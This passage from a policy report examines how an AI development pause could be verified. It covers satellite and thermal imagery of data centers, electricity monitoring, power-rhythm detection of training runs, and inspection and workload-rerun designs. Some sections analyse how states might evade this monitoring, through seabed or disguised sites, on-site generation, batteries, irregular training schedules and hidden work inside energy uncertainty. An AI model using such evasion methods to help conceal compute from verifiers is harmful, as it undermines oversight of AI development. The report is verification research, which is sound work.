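Epoch AI's database covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, by September 2026. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rapid early growth suggests that coverage was limited mainly by the researchers' time, and they deliberately leave out most sites that opened before 2024. Still, the best public database probably lacks more than half of the world's AI computing power, even though few owners are trying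 to hide it.

### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are also useful for checking claims about a known site. Krawec, a trained imagery analyst, tried this on two sites, one under construction and one in operation, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Krawec had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study and the database aren't fully independent.

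The site under construction was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but its April update gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

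The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a small plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. Outside observation exposed the violation and then helped confirm that the company had corrected it. Other sites may be harder to observe, since turbines are outdoors and a campaign group in Memphis can hire a plane.

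The study calls optical images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look generic. They are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. The study gives parked cars less weight than Epoch AI does, since they show only that staff are present. Analysts also can't tell how fast a fan is spinning, so counting cooling units indicates a site's capacity rather than its actual power use. For Colossus, the cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW.

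### Late buildings in 2026

Investors have since begun using the same techniques to check construction schedules. In April 2026 the Financial Times, working with the satellite analytics company SynMax, reported that almost 40 percent of American data center projects due that year risked finishing more than three months late, including projects for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied being behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax uses satellite images to grade each project's progress from 0 to 7. It also flies drones with heat cameras over one or two sites a week, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*, but a rival government would be unlikely to allow such flights.

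The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed a separate claim, that half of the American data center capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) traced the claim to a data provider that had counted about 5 gigawatts under construction out of 12 expected. By their own count, which uses a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They think the provider's count was lower because it tracked mostly large, publicly announced projects, many of them speculative.

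Knuhtsen and colleagues do not object to using satellite images to date a delay. The cloud company Nebius expected 100 MW at a New Jersey site by the end of 2025, and in September an executive involved in building it described the first 50 MW as imminent. Images from that month show cooling units for only half of that 50 MW, and workers were still installing the rest on December 15. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of tracking and so has a reason to praise it, but anyone with the images can check whether a cooling unit is on a roof. The dispute was over the national total, because it depended on which sites the analysts had counted. An agreement to pause would need both a reliable total and reliable facts about each site.

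### What heat adds

Optical images depend on sunlight, but thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they also work at night. The older Landsat 8 satellite has thermal pixels 100 meters across. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has pixels 3.5 meters across. Ajman's planned footprint of 100,000 square meters would cover about 10 of Landsat 8's thermal pixels and more than 8,000 of HotSat-2's.

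The finer pixels show which parts of a site are in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes images that show which substations and cooling units are under load, and a change from cold to warm that often appears days or weeks before the owner announces an opening. Clouds often block thermal images, although the company promises monitoring in any weather. Thermal images would still be a good check on a pause that shuts sites down completely.

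Heat is much less useful if a pause allows some computing to continue, because training and inference both heat the roof, and so does other computing. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which uses a great deal of electricity without training any AI.

Wasil and colleagues considered infrared promising for finding concealed sites because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. In theory, the sea is an exception. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents releasing up to 200 MW of heat. The warming equals the heat released each second divided by the heat capacity of the water that flows past each second. For a cluster 100 meters wide whose heat mixes through 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C.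 Coastal currents are usually faster, so natural temperature variation would hide the heat. In a lake with almost no current, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

HotSat-2's sharper pixels wouldn't solve this problem, because the satellite lacks the infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately. Teague and colleagues nevertheless think a state would be unlikely to choose the seabed. Large training runs need constant repairs by hand, and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, most of them unsuitable for heavy power cables. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the shipyards that would build the pressure vessels.

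### Ordinary buildings, reused buildings and tunnels

Teague and colleagues consider two hiding places on land more practical than the sea. An owner could put the chips in a mine or an excavated cavern, generate power on site and pass the construction off as mining. Repairs would be far easier than at sea, but the site would still have to release its heat, which might make it easier to find once it was running. Disguising the data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because equipment could arrive in normal shipments and workers coming and going would not look suspicious.

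Existing industrial buildings are an obvious place to hide a data center. xAI installed Colossus in a former appliance factory, and the only signs of its new use were the cooling units, substations and turbines outside. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, has converted buildings in Denton, Texas, for AI, and several still had no cooling units in images from October 2025. In both cases, new cooling equipment revealed the conversion. It would be harder to spot at a factory that already needed heavy cooling.

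Unusually dense cooling is the best visual sign of AI chips, because AI racks draw much more power than ordinary ones. Generators and substations are less useful signs because ordinary data centers have them too. Dense cooling indicates concentrated power, though, so a bitcoin mine can look similar.

It is uncertain how small a site satellites can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that they reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below that. The figure seems optimistic for disguised buildings. Krawec considered only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and still doubted that analysts could pick them out without a lead. Even if 10 MW is right, it is a high detection limit for a strict pause. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and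 10^26 in less than ten months.

Because of such doubts, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers, though it still calls for monitoring both.

### Sizing Horinger

For verifying a pause, satellite detection matters most in China, where public information is scarcest. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* (2026) reported a one-gigawatt site without a location, because the source hadn't given one. State media disclose more when they have an achievement to publicize. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) announced the opening of a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, which gives analysts an area to search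 in satellite images.

Epoch AI has published a detailed estimate for another site in Inner Mongolia, Huawei's campus at Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone had few cooling towers, so they probably held ordinary servers. That left four buildings in the West and South zones. The calculation then went as follows:

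| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate IT power | Type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76 percent in the area | 216 MW |
| Leave out one building | No sign that it was operating | 170 MW |
| Infer the chips | Huawei's sales, allowing four months from sale to use | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
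| Convert to H100-equivalents | Huawei's performance figures, about 0.76 for each 910C | 81,000 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's operation to June 2025, when an image showed fans ghosted by motion. In March 2026, water vapor was visible over some of that building's cooling towers, while a crane was still over the second building. By May the second building had moving fans and cars outside, and by August the third had moving fans. The page lists seven high-resolution images, so a building could have started operating weeks or months before the image that first showed it running. For the fourth building, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice that construction was complete and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

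The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, much wider than the usual error for electrical power. The occupancy rate and the type of chip both come from indirect evidence. Cottier and Bye checked that the total was plausible and found that it would have used about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold.

This uncertainty hardly affects the decision whether to monitor the site. If its chips can work together, Horinger could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours at the bottom of the range and 5 hours at the top. But the uncertainty makes it much harder to keep track of chips, because an owner could remove tens of thousands of them and the site would still fit the estimate.

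The Horinger figures also help assess the report about Z.ai. At the same ratio of chips to power, a full one-gigawatt site would need about 665,000 Ascend chips, and Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in the previous year. Z.ai may use other Chinese chips as well, but a large, partly empty building seems more likely than a full gigawatt of working hardware. A satellite image could settle much of this if the site's location were known.

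### Too many suspects

Searching a whole country for forbidden clusters can produce far more false alarms than real finds, a problem that does not arise when sizing a known site. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hold a forbidden cluster and that 5 of them do. A screening method that detects 90 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of other buildings would flag 4 or 5 of the hidden sites, along with about 200 factories, cold stores and ordinary data centers.

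| | Hidden sites | Innocent buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 9,995 |
| Flagged | 4.5 on average | About 200 |
| Missed or cleared | 0.5 on average | About 9,795 |

A flagged building would have about a 2 percent chance of being a hidden site. That is 44 times the chance for a building picked at random, but far too low to justify accusing anyone. There would also be a 41 percent chance that the analysts had missed at least one of the five hidden sites.

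A second screening method with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 4 and leave about 4 real sites, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first method's. In practice, their mistakes would often be related. A bitcoin mine has dense cooling and a hot roof, so optical and thermal images would both flag it. Electricity records might not rule out a mine either, though they could rule out many other buildings. The problem gets worse as the forbidden cluster gets smaller, because more buildings could hold one, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. With 100,000 candidates, a single method would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

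In a search, satellite images are mainly useful for showing inspectors where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that they will help find hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where, according to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan its inspections.

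### Taking the pictures first

Many of the best clues are visible only for a short time. While a data center is under construction, images of its foundations can show where the rows of racks will go, which helps estimate how many chips it could hold. Once the roof is on, satellites can no longer see this layout. Teague and colleagues similarly point out that satellites could not later detect a seabed cable laid before monitoring began.

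Governments considering a pause could therefore start building an archive of satellite images before they agree on anything. If inspectors later suspected a factory, they could check when its cooling units appeared and whether a new substation came with them. An archive would also make new construction easier to spot, because analysts could compare each building with its own past rather than with an idealized data center. That should reduce false alarms, since a cold store that has had the same fans for ten years is unlikely to be a hidden data center.

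Part of this archive already exists. Sentinel-2 takes free images regularly, but their resolution is too coarse to show fans. Sharp commercial images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so photographing 10,000 buildings once might cost between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars, far less than a single large data center. The largest gap is in sharp thermal images, because HotSat-2 began operating only in 2026 and nobody can now measure how warm a roof was in 2024.

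## What electricity use reveals

Satellite images show how much equipment a data center has, but not how heavily that equipment is being used. Electricity use is more direct evidence, because chips can't compute without power. It could help show whether a site exists, whether it is operating, and what it is running.

### Who can see what

A data center owner who wants power from the grid asks a utility for a connection and states how much the site will need. The utility supplies it through transmission lines and a substation, and a meter records how much the site uses. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so a site that draws 100 MW gives off about 100 MW of heat.

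| Evidence | What it shows | Can a foreign state observe it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Planned capacity, before the site opens | Only if someone publishes it |
| Utility meter | Actual use over time | No |
| Substation and transmission lines | The most the grid could supply | Usually, by satellite |
| Fuel deliveries | Roughly how much power the site generates | Trucks and tanks, but not the flow in a pipeline |
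| On-site turbines | Generating capacity and, from hot exhaust, whether they are running | Yes |
| Waste heat | Whether the site is running and, very roughly, how hard | Yes, in clear weather |

The country under suspicion therefore holds the most exact evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a rival could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. As a precedent, they mention economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. But national totals are much too coarse for finding data centers, since by Epoch AI's figures a gigawatt campus would use only about 0.08 percent of China's power.

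Heat is the best evidence that a state can collect from outside a data center, but converting it into an estimate of power use in megawatts is hard. Cooling towers evaporate water, so much of the heat leaves in the vapor instead of warming the surfaces that a thermal camera measures.

### Where sites stop standing out

The table compares the power use of AI sites with that of other customers. Every row except the last uses the earlier ratio of 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Most of the comparisons for sites of 10 MW or less come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

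| Site | H100-equivalents | Customers with similar power use | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus | 1.1 million | The city of Seattle, a few of the largest smelters | Yes, from almost everything |
| 100 MW site | 110,000 | Large crypto mines, smelters, other big data centers | From homes and most factories, but not from large mines |
| 10 MW hall | 11,000 | Ordinary data centers, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses | The utility would notice it, but not know that it was for AI |
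| 1 MW room | 1,100 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | No |
| 100 kW container | 110 | Mid-size businesses, or 100 American homes together | No |
| 16-H100 node, 15 to 22 kW | 16 | A small business, or 15 to 22 homes together | Only in an ordinary house |

Crypto mines are the hardest facilities to distinguish from large AI sites by electricity use. The US government has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. A gigawatt AI campus uses twice as much power as the largest mines, but a 100 MW AI site could be mistaken for a mine.

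The pattern of electricity use over a day rules out some candidate sites. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's use stays high around the clock. Mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and chemical plants also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably missed many in China. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of customers with similar power use.

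The smallest row matters because 16 H100s is the MIRI draft's registration limit. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lists a power budget of 17.7 kW for a rack of that size. Running the rack day and night would make a family home's electricity bill very unusual, but it would give nobody a reason to investigate a restaurant or a workshop.

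Electricity records are still a useful addition to images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual power supply. A plain warehouse that draws 10 MW all night would be worth inspecting. But this check depends on the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding the warehouse would probably control the utility too.

### Generating power on site

An owner can stay out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy form of concealment at any scale. On-site generation is also becoming normal among honest owners. According to Epoch AI, Stargate Abilene planned to start on its own natural gas turbines and connect to the grid as it grew. A large site with no grid connection would therefore not be suspicious in itself.

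A data center that generates its own electricity leaves physical evidence in place of the records. Its turbines stand outdoors and produce heat. If they convert 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, a 100 MW site burns fuel at a rate of 250 MW. All of that energy ends up as heat, so the site would give off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power.

Fuel is another clue. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 100 MW site would burn 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks. A 10 MW hall would need two trucks a day, which could easily go unnoticed in a busy industrial area, and a 16-H100 node would need a 200-liter drum every two days. American pollution rules effectively limit diesel to backup use at large sites, since gigawatt-scale generators could reach the threshold for major permits within hours. A government with a secret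 site could exempt itself from such rules, but it would still need the trucks. Natural gas is harder to spot, because a buried pipeline is visible only during construction.

A data center inside a power plant would be the hardest to detect, and Wasil and colleagues list this as a way around energy monitoring. Fuel, hot exhaust and heavy electrical equipment would all be expected at a power plant. A 10 MW hall would take 1 percent of a gigawatt plant's output before it reached the grid, and an outsider could hardly distinguish that from normal variation. At a hydroelectric dam, there would be no fuel to track. Very large sites would be harder to hide this way, because a gigawatt campus would take the plant's entire output and the plant's former customers would have to get their electricity somewhere else.

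### Confirming that a site is off

Evidence from electricity use is most useful when a pause shuts sites down completely, because inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips draw no electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator can cut the supply to every chip in a facility from a single point.

Thermal images can support this check from outside. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, notes that the image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine shows heat from its transformers separately from heat from its chillers. If an owner claimed that a site was off, they would have to explain why a transformer was warm when the chillers were cold.

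A drop in demand on the grid is weaker evidence. *Large Load Risk* (Henry) describes how a transmission line fault on July 22, 2026, led many data centers in Northern Virginia to disconnect from the grid. Demand fell by about 3,000 MW and the grid's frequency jumped. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a foreign embassy with a suitable instrument could have recorded the jump from a wall outlet. But the data centers had switched to backup power, not shut down. A reading from one outlet also can't show which sites were responsible, or even what kind of sites they were. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the grid regulator's highest-level alert covers crypto miners and large data centers generally, as well as AI training centers.

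Satellites also leave gaps between observations. SatVu says a future group of its satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, or once every 72 minutes on average. In clear weather, thermal images would very likely detect a run lasting several days, but Colossus 2 could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour, between two passes. Inspectors could close this gap with a meter on the supply cable.

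### The rhythm of training

If a pause lets sites keep serving users, the chips stay on and observers have to work out what the chips are doing. Total power use doesn't help much. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for each token, or piece of text, because calculating the gradients takes twice as much computation as running the model forward (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). But a site that serves three times as many tokens as another site trains on uses about as much energy.

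The timing of the power use is more revealing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then wait together while they exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while waiting. Because the chips are synchronized, the whole site's demand rises and falls with them, at rates ranging from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

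Users send their requests at different times. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes the fluctuations smaller. The difference between synchronized and independent chips grows with the size of the site. If the power use of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the swing is 10,000 times one chip's, but if each chip's use varies independently, most of the changes cancel out and the typical swing is only about 100 times one chip's, because it grows with the square root of the number of chips.

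Engineers have seen the training pattern in practice. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published readings from a large training job whose power use fluctuated mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. They warn that such swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. NASPI (2026), a grid measurement group, lists slow oscillations of 0.1 to 1 cycle a second and faster ones of 5 to 59. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes steep drops lasting tens of seconds while a cluster saves a backup of its work, and finds no similar patterns from inference. The US Department of Energy contrasts AI training centers with regular data centers, whose demand is relatively constant.

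Utilities can trace these swings to their source, with some effort. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines power swings at a Dominion Energy substation that served a data center; Dominion is a Virginia utility. The swings came to light after a line outage, so they first looked like a grid fault, but longer-term records pointed to a load cycling up and down.

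A foreign state would have no such records, and even the host country's may be inadequate. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) concludes that the grid's synchronized sensors measure slow oscillations very well but fast ones less accurately. ESIG, a grid engineering association, wants high-resolution meters at each facility, not just on lines that feed several customers.

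### How well a meter might detect training

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports the fullest test so far, a simulation that assumed a tamper-evident meter on a site's main supply. A program searched the power readings for a regular rhythm, even one whose speed drifted. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the owner did not try to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings from sites mainly doing inference.

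If each five-minute period had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. The researchers therefore combined a full day's recordings into one test, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent. Meta's standard rack readings would not be good enough, because the power supplies average over one second and the system records a value only every few seconds. Utilities often compare planned and actual use over periods of 5 to 15 minutes, which would erase the rhythm.

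Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. Only a highly irregular work schedule hid a large share of the recordings, 73 percent in its most effective version. The day-long test still caught 87 percent of the runs that used this version. In a small real experiment, training on the irregular schedule took 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

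These results are encouraging, but they depend on a model of how data centers use power. The part that covers training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based it on published research because measurements from the newest sites were not public. Kimpson and colleagues built the part that covers inference and have not checked it against real recordings.

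### Smoothing and mixed work

Data center operators have a good reason to remove the rhythm, since large swings can damage generators and other grid equipment. Ardestani and colleagues removed it at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Their software gives the chips meaningless calculations to do during the pauses. The swings disappeared from the site's power readings, and the training slowed by less than 3 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software for the company's own training jobs. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype, built at Stanford, that smooths a rack's demand with stored energy and requires no change to the training software.

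A steady power reading is therefore neither proof of inference nor a sign of cheating. It is less clear whether smoothing would hide training from a sensitive detector. In the simulation, filling in the pauses hid none of the training runs, but in Meta's readings the swings vanished. Both results could be correct, because a ripple too small to cause problems for the grid may still be regular enough to detect. Only recordings from a real site could settle the question.

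Batteries are a greater threat to the method, and the simulation left them out. A large enough battery could power the chips while they calculate and recharge while they wait, so the main meter would record constant demand. A meter on the battery itself would still show the rhythm of the training run, but inspectors would need access to the battery, which may be inside the racks.

At sites with mixed workloads, the detector can also mistake permitted work for prohibited training. Some inference has a regular power pattern like that of training, such as a bulk job that processes a long list of documents in equal batches. A site might also have permission for small training runs, which the detector would pick up too. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors, though they think temporary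 access to the code could make it feasible. Instruments closer to the chips do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe on a single chip's power cable to identify its type of work with 97 percent accuracy.

For a state watching from outside, without any of these instruments, a site that keeps serving users gives the least information of all.

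### Checking a cap on training

A site's energy use gives only a rough measure of the training done under a capped pause, because the energy per operation varies with the numbers the chips are multiplying, the format of those numbers, where the chips store them and the voltage. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting energy use into an approximate number of operations, but they warn that this may reveal only large violations.

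Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty would allow. They assumed that inspectors have a perfect meter and that the owner really did the work it declared. As a share of the site's maximum capacity, the energy reading then allows hidden work of up to

h × (e_high − e_low) / e_hidden

plus an allowance for uncertainty about cooling and other overhead. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and e_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, and each operation takes between 1 and 1.4 units of energy. If a hidden operation takes 1 unit, the owner could hide work equal to 20 percent of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time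 the chips have left.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 116 percent for hidden work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. Under the strictest extra conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work and measure it, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

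Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computation at a large site. If H100s behaved like the A100s in these tests, an operator with 10,000 of them could hide about 4.5×10^24 operations in 90 days, more than four times the MIRI draft's cap. At Colossus 2, the same share over the same period would be about 6.7×10^26 operations, more than xAI used to train Grok 4.

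## Checking what a known site is computing

The same chips can train models and serve them, and satellite images and power readings rarely show which a site is doing. If a pause lets sites keep running, inspectors have to go inside and check what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concluded that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing on their own, so the state under inspection has to cooperate.

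### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection starts with the owner declaring to the verifying body how many chips the site holds, what type they are, and how the halls, cooling and network fit together. Inspectors then compare the building with the declared design, much as nuclear inspectors check a reactor against its plans. They would want an explanation for any hall or outgoing data cable missing from the design, or for cooling far beyond what the declared chips need.

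Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. These visits could begin at once because they require access but no new technology. A site with 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks has about 1,400 racks. At five minutes a rack, three inspectors could count all the chips in a working week. They could then put numbered seals on the racks and leave cameras on the doors and loading docks until the next visit.

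Repairs make it harder to keep track of a site's chips. At the failure rate Meta reported, 100,000 chips would have about 48 hardware failures a day. If one failure in ten meant replacing a chip, nearly five chips a day, or about 1,750 a year, would legitimately leave their sealed racks. If these "broken" chips still worked, a year's worth could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. Inspectors would therefore have to keep or destroy whatever the owner removed and match the serial numbers against a chip registry.

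A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the inspecting side suspects, whether or not anyone has declared it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request one. The suspicion might come from a satellite image, an electricity record or an informant. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidate buildings, two unrelated screening methods left about eight suspect buildings, of which four were real. Inspectors could visit all the suspect buildings in a few weeks.

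An owner given notice of an inspection can stop a job and erase its files in minutes, but moving hardware takes longer. Ten thousand chips fill about 140 racks, all connected to power, network cables and cooling pipes, and removing them in a day would be difficult and conspicuous. A thousand chips fill only 14 racks, which would be easier to remove. Inspectors who visit at short notice are therefore likely to find a large undeclared cluster but unlikely to learn what it has been doing.

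An owner can also refuse to allow an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at RAND, cites nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal can support a presumption of guilt. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

Visual inspection inside the building is of limited use, because a hall full of chips looks the same whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

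### Recording the work and running it again

Workload verification borrows its basic idea from accounting. The owner keeps a record of what the chips did and cannot alter it afterwards, and the inspectors recheck a few entries that they pick at random. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, sets out a design for rivals as hostile as the United States and China might be. It is a working draft, and it works like this:

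1. **Record.** Devices called network taps copy the data passing along the site's cables. On an optical cable, the tap can be two strands of glass fused together, so that part of the light takes a second path.
2. **Fingerprint.** A device behind the tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the batch but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
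3. **Declare.** The owner lists which jobs the hashes belong to, such as an answer to a customer's request.
4. **Sample.** Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data to an isolated computer room. If the data are missing, or produce a different hash, the owner has failed the check.
5. **Rerun.** Trusted machines in the room repeat the job with the model and settings that the owner declared.
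6. **Compare.** If the output matches the recorded one, the declaration holds for that sample. A mismatch means that the declaration was false or that something malfunctioned, and an investigation has to find out which.

The machine repeating the job never receives the original output, so a compromised machine cannot copy it. Machines in the room can also run tests devised after the chips did the work, so a cheater would have to fool future inspection software as well as today's.

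It has to be hard to create two different messages with the same fingerprint. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives an example of two payment instructions, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, that have the same fingerprint under a common error-checking formula because someone adjusted a few characters of padding. The fingerprint also has to be long enough to make accidental matches rare. A link of 400 gigabits a second can carry 595 million of the smallest packets every second. At that rate, 64-bit hashes would produce their first accidental match after about nine seconds on average, and 128-bit hashes after about 1,200 years.

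Rerunning a job exactly is difficult because chips round their results as they add up long lists of numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. To reproduce the same result, the inspectors need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the owner divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component would prevent an exact match, and that forcing every owner to remove such components would slow legitimate work so much that people would move it to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that widely used inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. Cankaya has also reproduced the arithmetic of a small open model, Qwen3 4B, in an emulator.

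The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so repeating the five-thousandth step requires a copy of the model from just before it. Cankaya suggests beginning with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. This order suits an inference-only pause, in which every AI job at the site should be an approved model answering requests. Under a capped pause, inspectors would also have to check the permitted training, for which the methods are less mature.

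### How many checks are enough

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records comes from forbidden work and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one forbidden record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 percent of the records are forbidden, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million. If only 0.1 percent of the records are forbidden, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks.

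This makes larger sites harder to check, because a cap is a fixed number of operations and a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger site. The table shows the effect for sites of three sizes over 90 days, assuming 40 percent utilization and that inspectors sample equal slices of chip time.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Share taken by a 10^24 run | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Checks for a 10^26 run |
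|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative site | 10,000 | 3.2% | 92 | Cannot finish in 90 days |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 0.40% | About 750 | 6 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 0.022% | About 14,000 | 136 |

Even 14,000 checks come to only about 150 a day. If each slice is an hour of one chip's work, six or seven chips could repeat them all. Exact emulation is slower than the original computation, but even if it were a hundred times slower, the checks would take fewer than 700 chips at a site with nearly 1.5 million.

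The arithmetic depends most on the assumption that the records include every piece of work. If a forbidden run leaves no trace in them, its chance of discovery is zero however many checks the inspectors make. The owner must also be unable to predict or influence which work the inspectors check, and the inspectors must recognize forbidden work when they check it. If they recognize it only half the time, the 95 percent in the first example drops to 78.

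False alarms are a further problem. If one honest record in a thousand failed its check because of a fault, 14,000 checks at Colossus 2 would produce about 14 false alarms, and a 10^24 run would add about three more failures. Nobody could safely accuse the owner on that basis. The same commenter warned that a cheat could stay within the normal rate of false alarms and let the inspectors get used to ignoring them. Cankaya recognizes this difficulty and wants the two sides to agree in advance on stages of investigation, but the draft does not yet specify them. For a large site and a strict cap, the rate of unexplained faults would have to be far below one in a thousand.

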